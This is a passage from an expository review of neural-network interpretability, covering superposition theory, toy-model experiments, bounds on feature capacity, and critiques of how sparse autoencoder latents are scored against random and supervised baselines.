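A person can design codes like these by hand. Elhage and colleagues investigated whether training would find them. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Their network compresses the list of features f into an activation Wf with fewer dimensions, then tries to rebuild the list:

rebuilt f = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

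Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The decoder uses the same directions as the encoder, so it takes the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction, adds that feature's constant from b and applies a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the researchers assign to it.

One version had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, it represented more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the code for two features in one dimension. When features were rarer still, other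 arrangements appeared.

Splitting the loss by the number of active features shows why. When features are rare, nearly every non-blank input has one active feature, so those inputs dominate the loss. For these inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference without increasing the loss, and a slightly negative constant removes small positive interference too. The overlap increases the loss mainly on inputs with several active features, which are uncommon. Without a ReLU, nothing removes the interference, and Elhage and colleagues note that representing more features than dimensions is then never worthwhile.

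They also mapped when two features share one dimension, training ten networks at each of many settings that varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was. The networks either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored both features in it with opposite signs, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. The researchers predicted a similar map by calculating the loss of these three solutions. In a comment on the paper, cited by Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly and found another solution. When both features are common and important, both can get a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign, so the network stores something like their sum.

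### Pentagons and fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D = (squared length of its direction) / (sum of squared projections of all the directions onto it)

The sum includes the feature's own direction. For three unit-length directions 120 degrees apart, D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. It is 1/2 for a pair of opposites and 2/5 for five directions arranged as a regular pentagon. The total over all features can't exceed m, so it makes sense to call these numbers fractions of a dimension. For example, the pentagon's five fractions add up to 5 × 2/5 = 2.

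The trained features clustered at a few such values: 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 (a square antiprism, or a cube with one face twisted). These shapes tended to lie at right angles to each other, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. When five features shared a plane and one became rarer than the rest, its neighbours moved into its space. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two pairs of opposites.

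Elhage and colleagues suspected that this was partly a quirk of their model, and results from other models support that suspicion. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied a model with a quadratic objective and found that features could form one large shared block instead of many small shapes. Rarity still favored sharing in that model, because sharing a dimension can help only if a feature's average fourth power is more than 3 times the square of its average square. For a feature that is 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, this ratio is 1/p, so the feature must be active less than a third of the time.

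*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that, in a close relative of the toy model, superposition can be the best solution and not just one that training gets stuck in. This model replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and leaves out the constants. The proof compares how far the best network can reduce the loss below that of a network that always returns zeros. With the cube and enough very rare features, the reduction grows in proportion to m³ if directions may overlap, but only in proportion to m if they must be at right angles. The proof doesn't cover networks with ReLUs.

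The toy model shows that a small network can learn superposition. But it is trained to reproduce every feature in a set of independent features it is given, while a language model is trained only to make good predictions and is given no such set. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared dot products, added up over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least

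d(d − m)/m

The bound follows from the d-by-d table of all the dot products. The d entries on its diagonal are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions have only m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least d²/m, with the minimum reached when those m are equal. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table, so subtracting d for the diagonal leaves a bound of d²/m − d for the other entries. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane reach it exactly. The bound is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5, and the six ordered pairs have squared dot products of 0.25 each, which also sum to 1.5.

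The total is large for large d, but it is spread over many pairs. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared overlap has to be only about 0.00023, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.015, about the same as between two random directions. The average never has to exceed 1/m, however many features there are. So the overlap between any two features can be tiny. The difficulty arises when many features are active at once, because their small contributions to the reading of another feature add up.

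### How many features fit?

Suppose k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, and the overlap between any two feature directions is at most μ. In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign, and the error in reading a feature is about kμ. Keeping the error below ε requires μ to be below ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions have overlaps of roughly 1/√m, apart from a logarithmic factor, so m has to grow with k².

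*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width of order k² log d is enough for one fixed linear map to read every combination of up to k out of d features. It also proves that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary however the directions are chosen, even if the map reads a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't help in the worst case.

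In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, exact recovery is guaranteed with a width of order k log(d/k), which grows only linearly with k. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because compressed sensing allows a different kind of decoder. Given an activation, that decoder finds the combination of features with the smallest total size that would produce it, much like the decoder that recovered red and green above.

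Both results are correct because they concern different ways of reading features from the same kind of sum. A fixed linear map applies the same weights whatever else is active, so the weights for each feature have to be nearly at right angles to every other feature's direction. A decoder that searches for the active features can account for the interference between them. An activation can therefore contain all the feature values even when no fixed linear map can extract them.

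In both cases, the required width grows only with the logarithm of d. If k stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, even for a linear reader, so it is mathematically possible to have far more features than dimensions.

The k² also comes from demanding success on every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, drops that demand. If the directions are random and the set of active features is chosen without regard to them, the contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the typical error grows with √k instead of k. A linear reader then needs a width of order k log d. For 100,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the two papers give these sufficient widths:

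| Active features | Enough for one typical combination | Enough for every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 2,700 | about 88,000 |
| 40 | about 5,400 | about 354,000 |

These widths are guaranteed to work, but smaller ones may too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for a decoder with a ReLU and features that are either on or off. With well-chosen directions, the decoder can identify up to about √m active features in the worst case, but up to about m/log d if the active features are random.

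For a language model with a few thousand dimensions, the table suggests that a linear reader could handle dozens of active features on ordinary text, though it would fail on some unusual combinations. This assumes that the model's directions behave like random ones, and these theorems don't guarantee that training produces such directions.

### When overlap helps

Real features aren't independent. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder like the one in the toy model on passages from Wikipedia. Each feature was the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words in a passage. When the layer was narrow, or when training penalized large weights, words with related meanings ended up with similar directions.

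This arrangement helps here, though it would be bad in the original toy model, where overlap was something to minimize or filter out. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when "December" is present and raises the reading for "Christmas", the change is usually in the right direction. In the extreme case, as with the colours and shapes of the cubes and eggs, the features vary together so closely that they have only m independent ways of varying, and a linear decoder recovers all of them without error. The same mechanism can arrange the months in a circle.

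A layer can hold more nameable features when they are correlated than when they are independent, but the higher count is less impressive. If the decoder reads "Christmas" partly from "December", the two features take up less room because they carry less separate information. The decoder is also more likely to make mistakes when the usual pattern fails, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

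### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons originally motivated the hypothesis, but they can also appear in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks. The weights are random before training, so several features may by chance start out tied most strongly to the same neuron. Training with noise, or with a penalty that favours sparse activity, can then strengthen those ties, so that the features still share the neuron after training. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

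Such collisions are likely even when neurons far outnumber features. If 100 features each start closest to one of 1,000 neurons at random, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs will share one, even though giving every feature its own neuron would leave 90% of the neurons unused.

A polysemantic neuron may reflect a shortage of dimensions, feature directions that are rotated relative to the neurons, or an accident of initialization. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. One obvious test is to widen the network, since more dimensions should relieve a shortage, while accidental sharing could persist, though perhaps less often. But a wider network might also learn more features, so the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how many features the network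 has.

### Evidence from trained networks

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used probes limited to k neurons to argue that the early layers of language models represent compound words with combinations of polysemantic neurons. That fits superposition, but it doesn't by itself show that there are more such features than dimensions.

Word vectors are a clearer case of overlapping units. Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that, under a simple model of how text arises, the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its meanings, with more weight on the common ones. They recovered these meaning vectors by sparse coding. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the vector for "tie" contains parts close to words for clothing and to words for competition results. A current language model, however, can use context to tell which meaning applies.

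The relationship between loss and model size provides a different kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that if a network with m dimensions represents far more than m features, and their directions are spread evenly, the average squared overlap between them is 1/m, so the loss due to interference should also fall in proportion to 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues fitted open-weight language models and found that the loss falls as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then multiply the loss by about 0.53, compared with the predicted 0.5.

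This is close, but other things besides interference also change with width, so matching exponents can't identify the cause. The toy model also predicts an exponent other than 1 when some features are much more common than others. Liu and colleagues treated vocabulary items as the features and examined the last layer, where a model typically has tens of thousands of word vectors and only thousands of dimensions. That layer has more directions than dimensions by design, so the result provides little evidence about the middle layers.

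#### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. Superposition could explain why such changes exist. Interference is usually small because its many contributions cancel, but an attacker can search for the rare combination in which they all add up. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to this weakness, and Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

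The best-controlled test, again as described by Shi and colleagues, is by Stevinson and colleagues (2026). They worked out which small change would best exploit the overlap between directions in a simple classifier, then compared it with the attacks that a standard method found. The two were nearly parallel (cosines of 0.92 to 0.97). When they gave the classifier as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This is good evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability, although widening the classifier changed more than the overlap. It doesn't show that overlap causes most of the vulnerability in ordinary networks.

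Results from larger networks are mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, their measure of features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99, and the measure fell when they trained the models to resist attacks. Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that such training can increase the number of features, at least on simple tasks in networks with ample capacity.

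The disagreement may be partly about measurement. Bereska and colleagues count features by training a sparse autoencoder and calculating each latent's share of the total activity. The count is the exponential of the entropy of those shares, so two latents with equal shares count as 2 features, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. But if the autoencoder splits one of two equal latents into two halves, the count rises from 2 to 2.8 although the network hasn't changed. Gorton and Lewis relied on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations of the ResNet18 image classifier, which is also only loosely related to the number of features.

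### Has anyone counted more features than dimensions?

The direct way to establish overcompleteness is to name more than m features, show that they can vary separately, and recover all of them from one layer with a single decoder. None of the evidence above does this for a language model's middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

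We can't count a network's features by the size of a dictionary, because researchers choose that size. In an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, many may split or combine whatever variables the network uses, as the atoms did in the four-atom dictionary for colour and shape.

The other shortcut uses the vocabulary. The first layer of a language model stores one vector for each of tens of thousands of words and word pieces. If the vectors all differ, some decoder can tell which one is present. By the definition above, this is superposition with a packing degree well above 1, but only one of these features is active at a time. Storing which item from a long list is present is much easier than storing 20 properties that can appear in any combination.

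A better test could use properties that a computer can label automatically. For a layer with 512 dimensions, for example, researchers could choose 2,000 moderately rare words and label whether each appeared in the last 50 words of the text. They would train one decoder on part of the data to recover these labels from the layer's activations, then count how many of the 2,000 it recovers on new text, excluding any that the others predict. A low count wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because the model may not need to keep this information in a single activation, or may store it in a form that the decoder can't read.

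A count above 512 would show that the layer's packing degree for those properties is above 1. As with any probe, the researchers would also need to run the test on a copy with random weights, because random directions are good at storing sparse features.

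## Do the recovered units mean anything?

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands or millions of candidate features, called latents, without anyone choosing the properties in advance. Researchers then have to work out what each latent stands for, if anything. The first large studies concentrated on finding good descriptions of the latents. Most comparisons with random directions and random networks came later, and they considerably weakened the case that latents are meaningful.

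### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their main claim was that latents are much more monosemantic (having a single meaning) than neurons. They closely examined four latents from a dictionary of 4,096. The four respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters.

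They picked these four because a simple program can recognise the text each one responds to, and they called the selection cherry-picked. Only 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) were in Arabic script, but the share was 81% among tokens on which the Arabic latent was active. It was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. The latent also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent was active instead.

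The latent's effects on the model's output are better evidence, because the autoencoder wasn't trained on that output. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The researchers also prompted the model with a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum, and the text the model then produced fitted the latent's description.

Four hand-picked latents are weak evidence about the other 4,092. To test typical ones, one author scored examples without knowing whether they came from latents or neurons. The examples covered 11 evenly spaced levels of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you see only their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't guess what it stood for. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.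 The test was small, with one annotator and 162 units, and the researchers had first excluded 460 latents that fired almost never or not at all.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, but about 65% of those in the largest never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The most famous latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

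A latent for errors in code is better evidence that units are meaningful, because the researchers tried to rule out other descriptions of it. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. The model reported an error in correct code when the researchers set the latent high, and gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault when they set it far below zero.

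Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the researchers held its activation at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

Templeton and colleagues chose their detailed examples because they were easy to interpret, and said that the examples weren't representative. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents scored higher on average. This comparison looks less impressive now that Tigges and colleagues have argued that short descriptions predict the activity of most neurons in a newer model. Neurons are also a weak baseline, because random directions might score higher than they do too.

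### How meaning gets a score

The oldest method is to collect the inputs on which a unit is most active and look for something they share. This is quick, but it leaves out the inputs that activate the unit less strongly.

Researchers with millions of latents have to automate the work of describing them. A language model reads examples with a latent's active tokens marked and writes a description. A model then uses only this description to predict where the latent is active in new text. Bricken and colleagues asked for 540 predictions per latent and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

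*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions that take less compute. In *detection*, the model predicts which passages contain tokens that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, the model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The usual score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

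All of these scores depend on which examples the researcher includes. Suppose we have 100 passages about dogs, of which 10 are about greyhounds, and a latent fires on all 10 of those and on 20 of the rest. We can describe it in at least two ways:

| Description | Firings that fit the description | Fitting passages on which the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 30 of 30 | 30 of 100 |
| "Greyhounds" | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

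The middle column measures specificity and the last one measures sensitivity. A vague label can score well on specificity alone, since "animals" would also fit all 30 firings. A prediction test that draws its negative examples from random text has a similar weakness. Few random passages mention dogs, so the test would rarely include the 70 dog passages on which the latent doesn't fire, and "dogs" would look almost perfect. The test needs to include near misses like these to show that the label is too broad.

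Templeton and colleagues mostly measured specificity. They asked Claude 3 Opus to grade about 1,000 activations of each chosen latent on a scale from 0 (text unrelated to the latent's description) to 3 (text that matched it cleanly). Strong activations scored well and weak ones scored lower. For example, a latent for transport infrastructure activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activity in each one.

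Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a description of a unit, written only from the inputs that activate it, could be used to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. A language model using these descriptions was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between latents and neurons is harder to dismiss here than a gap in predicted activity, because the descriptions were based on the network's inputs and the test on its outputs.

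### Random directions look meaningful too

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the oldest method, looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate a unit most, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before sparse autoencoders became popular. BERT is a language model whose final layer can summarise a sentence in 768 numbers. The researchers took one of these numbers, or a random direction, and found the ten sentences with the highest values. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set, without knowing which sets contained random sentences instead.

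Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. For both coordinates and random directions, the patterns covered about seven of the ten sentences. So the sentences that score highest on a coordinate usually have something in common, but this isn't evidence that the coordinate is special.

The patterns also differed between collections of text. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described events, and in novels they described characters pulling out documents, cards and walkie-talkies. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

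Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT puts similar sentences close together. In a two-dimensional layer, for example, sentences about songs might lie near (5, 0), those about football near (0, 5) and those about recipes near (−4, −4). Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the three groups score about 4, 3 and −5.6, so the top ten sentences are all about songs. Along (0.6, 0.8), they are all about football. Along almost any direction, the top sentences all come from one group. If we remove the songs from the collection, the top sentences along the first direction are also about football, although the model hasn't changed.

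Bricken and colleagues guarded against part of this by sampling weak activations. Football scores 3 on the direction (0.8, 0.6), so an annotator who saw the whole range of activations would notice that the direction wasn't specific to songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections of text, which guards against the rest.

#### Networks that never learned anything

Heap and colleagues asked whether a network must be trained for its latents to have good descriptions. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They also gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable representation, and expected descriptions to fail there.

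They did fail, scoring close to chance on fuzzing. In the largest model, though, the scores for the copies with random weights overlapped those for the trained model. Random copies of small models scored worse than the trained versions, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained a dictionary on it. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others.

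A likely reason for the high scores is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector and passes much of that information on. A latent that fires on the word "file" can then be accurately described as "the word 'file'", but this description is about the text, not anything the network has learned.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random copies. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that fires on a single token has 0. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random copies it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

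High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. The models with a new vector for every token had high entropy too, and their latents fired on many tokens for no reason anyone could describe. The code-error latent from Claude 3 Sonnet also fires on many different tokens, but its description held up against several attempts to disprove it. No single word like "file" explains such a latent. However, you can't tell from a dictionary's average score how many of these latents it contains.

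#### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made the autoencoder random instead. They trained dictionaries on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B under three restrictions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the atoms stay at random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random, apart from its threshold, and the atoms learn.
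- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each atom can move, but the cosine between it and its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

They report that these restricted dictionaries did about as well as ordinary ones on automated descriptions, predicting named properties from individual latents, and making targeted edits to the model. The table compares the main scores with their controls.

| What the score measures | Control | Usual units | Control's result |
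|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the top ten sentences | Random directions in BERT | 80% | 82% |
| Descriptions that predict firing | Random weights, largest Pythia model | well above chance | similar |
| Variety of tokens per latent | Random weights, Pythia models | rises through the layers | lower, with no such rise |
| Descriptions that predict firing | Partly random dictionaries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
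| Properties read from individual latents | Partly random dictionaries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits | Partly random dictionaries | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Only the variety of tokens clearly separates the usual units from their control. The score for edits doesn't clearly separate them, which is worrying because interventions are supposed to be the harder test.

But the autoencoders can still learn a lot under the three restrictions. A description score depends on when a latent fires, and the encoder can learn this even when the decoder is frozen. A latent could respond only to French while its atom points in an arbitrary direction. When the encoder is frozen, patterns in the latents' activity are less surprising given the result for random directions in BERT.

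Shi and colleagues describe the soft-frozen atoms as barely moving from their starting points, which is misleading. An atom of length 1 can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to it. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions at this stage, so two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. An atom with a cosine of 0.6 to a direction that the network uses has therefore learned a good deal about that direction.

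These results are a strong objection to the scores and a weaker one to the dictionaries. They show that a dictionary can score 0.87 without having the right atoms, so a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that it has them. A dictionary with that score may still have the right atoms, but the score can't establish whether it does.

### When the answer is known

In artificial data, researchers know the right atoms because they put them there. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

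An autoencoder that kept the 20 largest latents on every input recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions when all were equally common. The other three designs recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. It found 3 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, although its reconstructed activations still captured about two thirds of the variance.

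The first design's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of their method. A small change in design made the difference. In a language model, nobody could tell whether a design had found the directions from how well it rebuilt the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much more common than others. The rarest appeared in about 3 in a million inputs and the most common in about 6 in a hundred. The best design recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. If the features in language models vary similarly in frequency, this suggests that dictionaries will mostly miss the rare ones, at least when so many are active at once. The artificial layer had a fifth as many active directions as dimensions, a much higher ratio than researchers usually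 allow in a language model's dictionary.

Board games let researchers check what latents mean against a known answer, in a network that has learned for itself. A program can work out the position on a chessboard from the list of moves, so a researcher can test whether a latent stands for a white knight on a particular square without needing anyone to describe the latent. Heap and colleagues mention that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) were far more successful at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights.

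The language experiments failed to produce this result, plausibly because the word "file" is already in the input, whereas the position of a knight depends on the whole history of the game, and a random network has no reason to keep track of it. Heap and colleagues don't think that a method's success on chess or text predicts its success on the other. They expect particular concepts to be rare in text, but a useful chess concept, such as a fork by a knight, needn't be.

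For language itself, the best substitute is a task simple enough that researchers can list the relevant properties. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". The correct answer depends on which name appears twice, which appears once and the order of the two names. All three are known for every sentence, so the researchers could build a supervised dictionary from labelled activations, with an atom for each name in each role.

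If these atoms are right, replacing Mary's atom with Anna's should make the model answer "Anna". Such edits worked well with the supervised dictionary. The sparse autoencoders also found interpretable latents for the task, but edits with them gave less control over the model.

This separates whether the model has meaningful units from whether a dictionary finds them, which people often treat as one question. The success of the supervised dictionary is good evidence that the model has directions for these properties and uses them. The weaker results for sparse autoencoders suggest that a dictionary can miss, split or merge units that exist. Most tasks have no supervised dictionary for comparison, so a poor result from a sparse autoencoder could mean either that it failed to recover the units or that the model has none.

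### What it means to lose to a probe

A researcher who knows which property to look for can train a probe on labelled examples instead of using a dictionary. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering the model on a benchmark of 500 concepts. The same year, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on latents had no consistent advantage over probes trained directly on activations, even in difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled examples. Korznikov and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that sparse autoencoders underperform in applications and generalise poorly.

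*Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, a 2026 reply, disputes the general verdict. The claim in its title is modest, though, because a method that can outperform simple baselines may still do worse than them in most cases.

It may seem odd that latents could lose at all. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly, so that a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . A probe with weights p computes

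p · a = f₁(p · w₁) + f₂(p · w₂) + …

The right-hand side is a probe on the latents, with weight p · w₁ on the first, p · w₂ on the second and so on, that makes the same predictions as the original probe. If probes on latents do worse in practice, there are three obvious explanations. The dictionary may have failed to rebuild the part of the activation that mattered for the prediction. The comparison may have limited the probe to a few latents. Or there may have been too few labelled examples to learn the right weights for tens of thousands of latents.

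All of these results could hold even if the units exist. Suppose half of a set of texts are legal, and half of the legal ones are contracts while the rest are court rulings. The network has one unit for contracts and another for rulings, and a dictionary finds both perfectly. If we have to detect legal texts with a single latent, we can use the one for contracts. It correctly classifies the contracts (25% of all the texts) and the texts that aren't legal (50%), but misses the rulings, so its accuracy is 75%. A probe trained on the label "legal" could get 100% by adding the two directions together. The single latent does worse because the label covers two of the network's units.

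Outperforming another dictionary is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's real variables. In the layer with the cubes and eggs, those variables are colour and shape, but a dictionary with one atom per kind of object would be better at detecting red cubes because it can do so with a single latent.

Because probes detect many concepts better than dictionary latents do, someone who wants to detect a known property has little practical reason to prefer a dictionary. The result also counts somewhat against the stronger claim that dictionaries recover the network's own stock of nameable units. If a network had one unit for each of 500 ordinary concepts and a dictionary had found them all, the matching latents should be hard to beat. Since they lose on so many concepts, either the dictionary missed the units or the network divides things up differently from the people who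 wrote the list of concepts. Probes can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because a probe will find a direction for "legal" in either case.

Steering comparisons have less bearing on the question. Prompting is the simplest way to make a model talk about a bridge, but its success is not a good reason to conclude that the model has no direction for bridges.

### Dogs, greyhounds and loop counters

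In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith points out that nobody has a clear test of what makes a concept simple, a problem that better scores wouldn't remove. "Dog" seems simple, but we could see it as a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, it's unclear whether a network should have a unit for each or represent greyhounds as a variation on dogs. Cammarata and Nanda's disagreement over the cat-and-car neuron comes from the same uncertainty about how broad a single meaning can be.

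One reply is that comparisons are enough. Smith himself accepts that a particular atom can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, which was Bricken and colleagues' main claim. That is enough to justify using atoms as a tool, but it doesn't show that a network contains a definite set of meaningful units, because the comparison doesn't determine where the list of units ends.

A second reply is to judge a description by how well it predicts when the latent fires, regardless of simplicity. The latent that fired on all 10 greyhound passages and 20 of the other 90 dog passages is better described by "greyhounds, and about a fifth of other dogs" than by "greyhounds" or "dogs" alone. But longer descriptions nearly always predict better, and the longest just lists the inputs that make the latent fire. To prevent this, we have to penalize length and choose how heavily to do so, much as we choose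 the sparsity penalty λ.

Bricken and colleagues gave an argument that supports Smith's side, although they made it for a different purpose. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly after A and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A or B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and training favours this neuron with two meanings because the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

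In that network, "A or B" is the real variable. No dictionary could separate A from B afterwards, because the neuron has the same value for both. A person who found the neuron would call it polysemantic if A and B were cats and cars, but clean if they were cats and dogs, even though the network would be doing the same thing in both cases.

#### Variables that match nothing in the input

Even if concepts had clear boundaries, some of a network's variables might not stand for anything in the text. Smith's example is the counter in a loop, which records how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has an exact function inside the program but needn't correspond to any property of the input or output. An annotator looking at the passages that activate a latent for such a variable would probably find no pattern and give the latent a low score.

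Smith acknowledges that researchers seem to have found something similar, a latent for the nth item in a list. But an item's position is visible in the text, so this latent does match a property of the input. The latent for addition in Claude 3 Sonnet is a closer case, because the model has to work out that a function performs addition by calling another function, though a person reading the code can work this out too.

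The scores may therefore be biased against the units that are most useful for understanding how a network computes. A dictionary with 70% interpretable latents could be better than one with 90% if the latents people couldn't interpret were internal variables. One commenter on the essay adds that existing methods probably can't distinguish features that aren't directions from features that are directions but mean nothing to people. In both cases, a researcher sees latents with no good description.

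Interventions can help test whether a latent is meaningful. If a latent counts repetitions in a loop, raising it by one step should make the network stop one repetition earlier or later, whatever the text is about. An arbitrary mixture of features is unlikely to have that effect. This test needs no annotator, but it requires a guess about which computation the latent belongs to.

#### Meaning as use

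Smith's last objection is that a unit may have no fixed meaning outside the computation that uses it. He studied how small Pythia models make verbs agree with nouns across a clause, as in "the keys that the man lost are". Several latents seemed to record whether the noun was singular or plural, but when he looked at the text that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, many appeared to have a more specific role. He argues that this doesn't make the specific role their true meaning, because within the agreement computation they indicate the noun's number.

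A defender of monosemanticity could answer that the description was too narrow, and that a better one would cover both roles. This sometimes works, as it did for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, whose inputs seemed unrelated until they looked at its output. From the beginning, Bricken and colleagues' standard also required that people be able to interpret a latent's effects on later computation, and that this interpretation agree with the one drawn from its inputs.

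In their one-layer model this was fairly easy to check, because a latent's effect on the score of each possible next token is almost a fixed multiple of its activity. In a deeper network, dozens of later layers can read the same latent, and one may use it for grammatical agreement while another uses it for something else. The more these uses differ, the less accurately a single label describes the latent.

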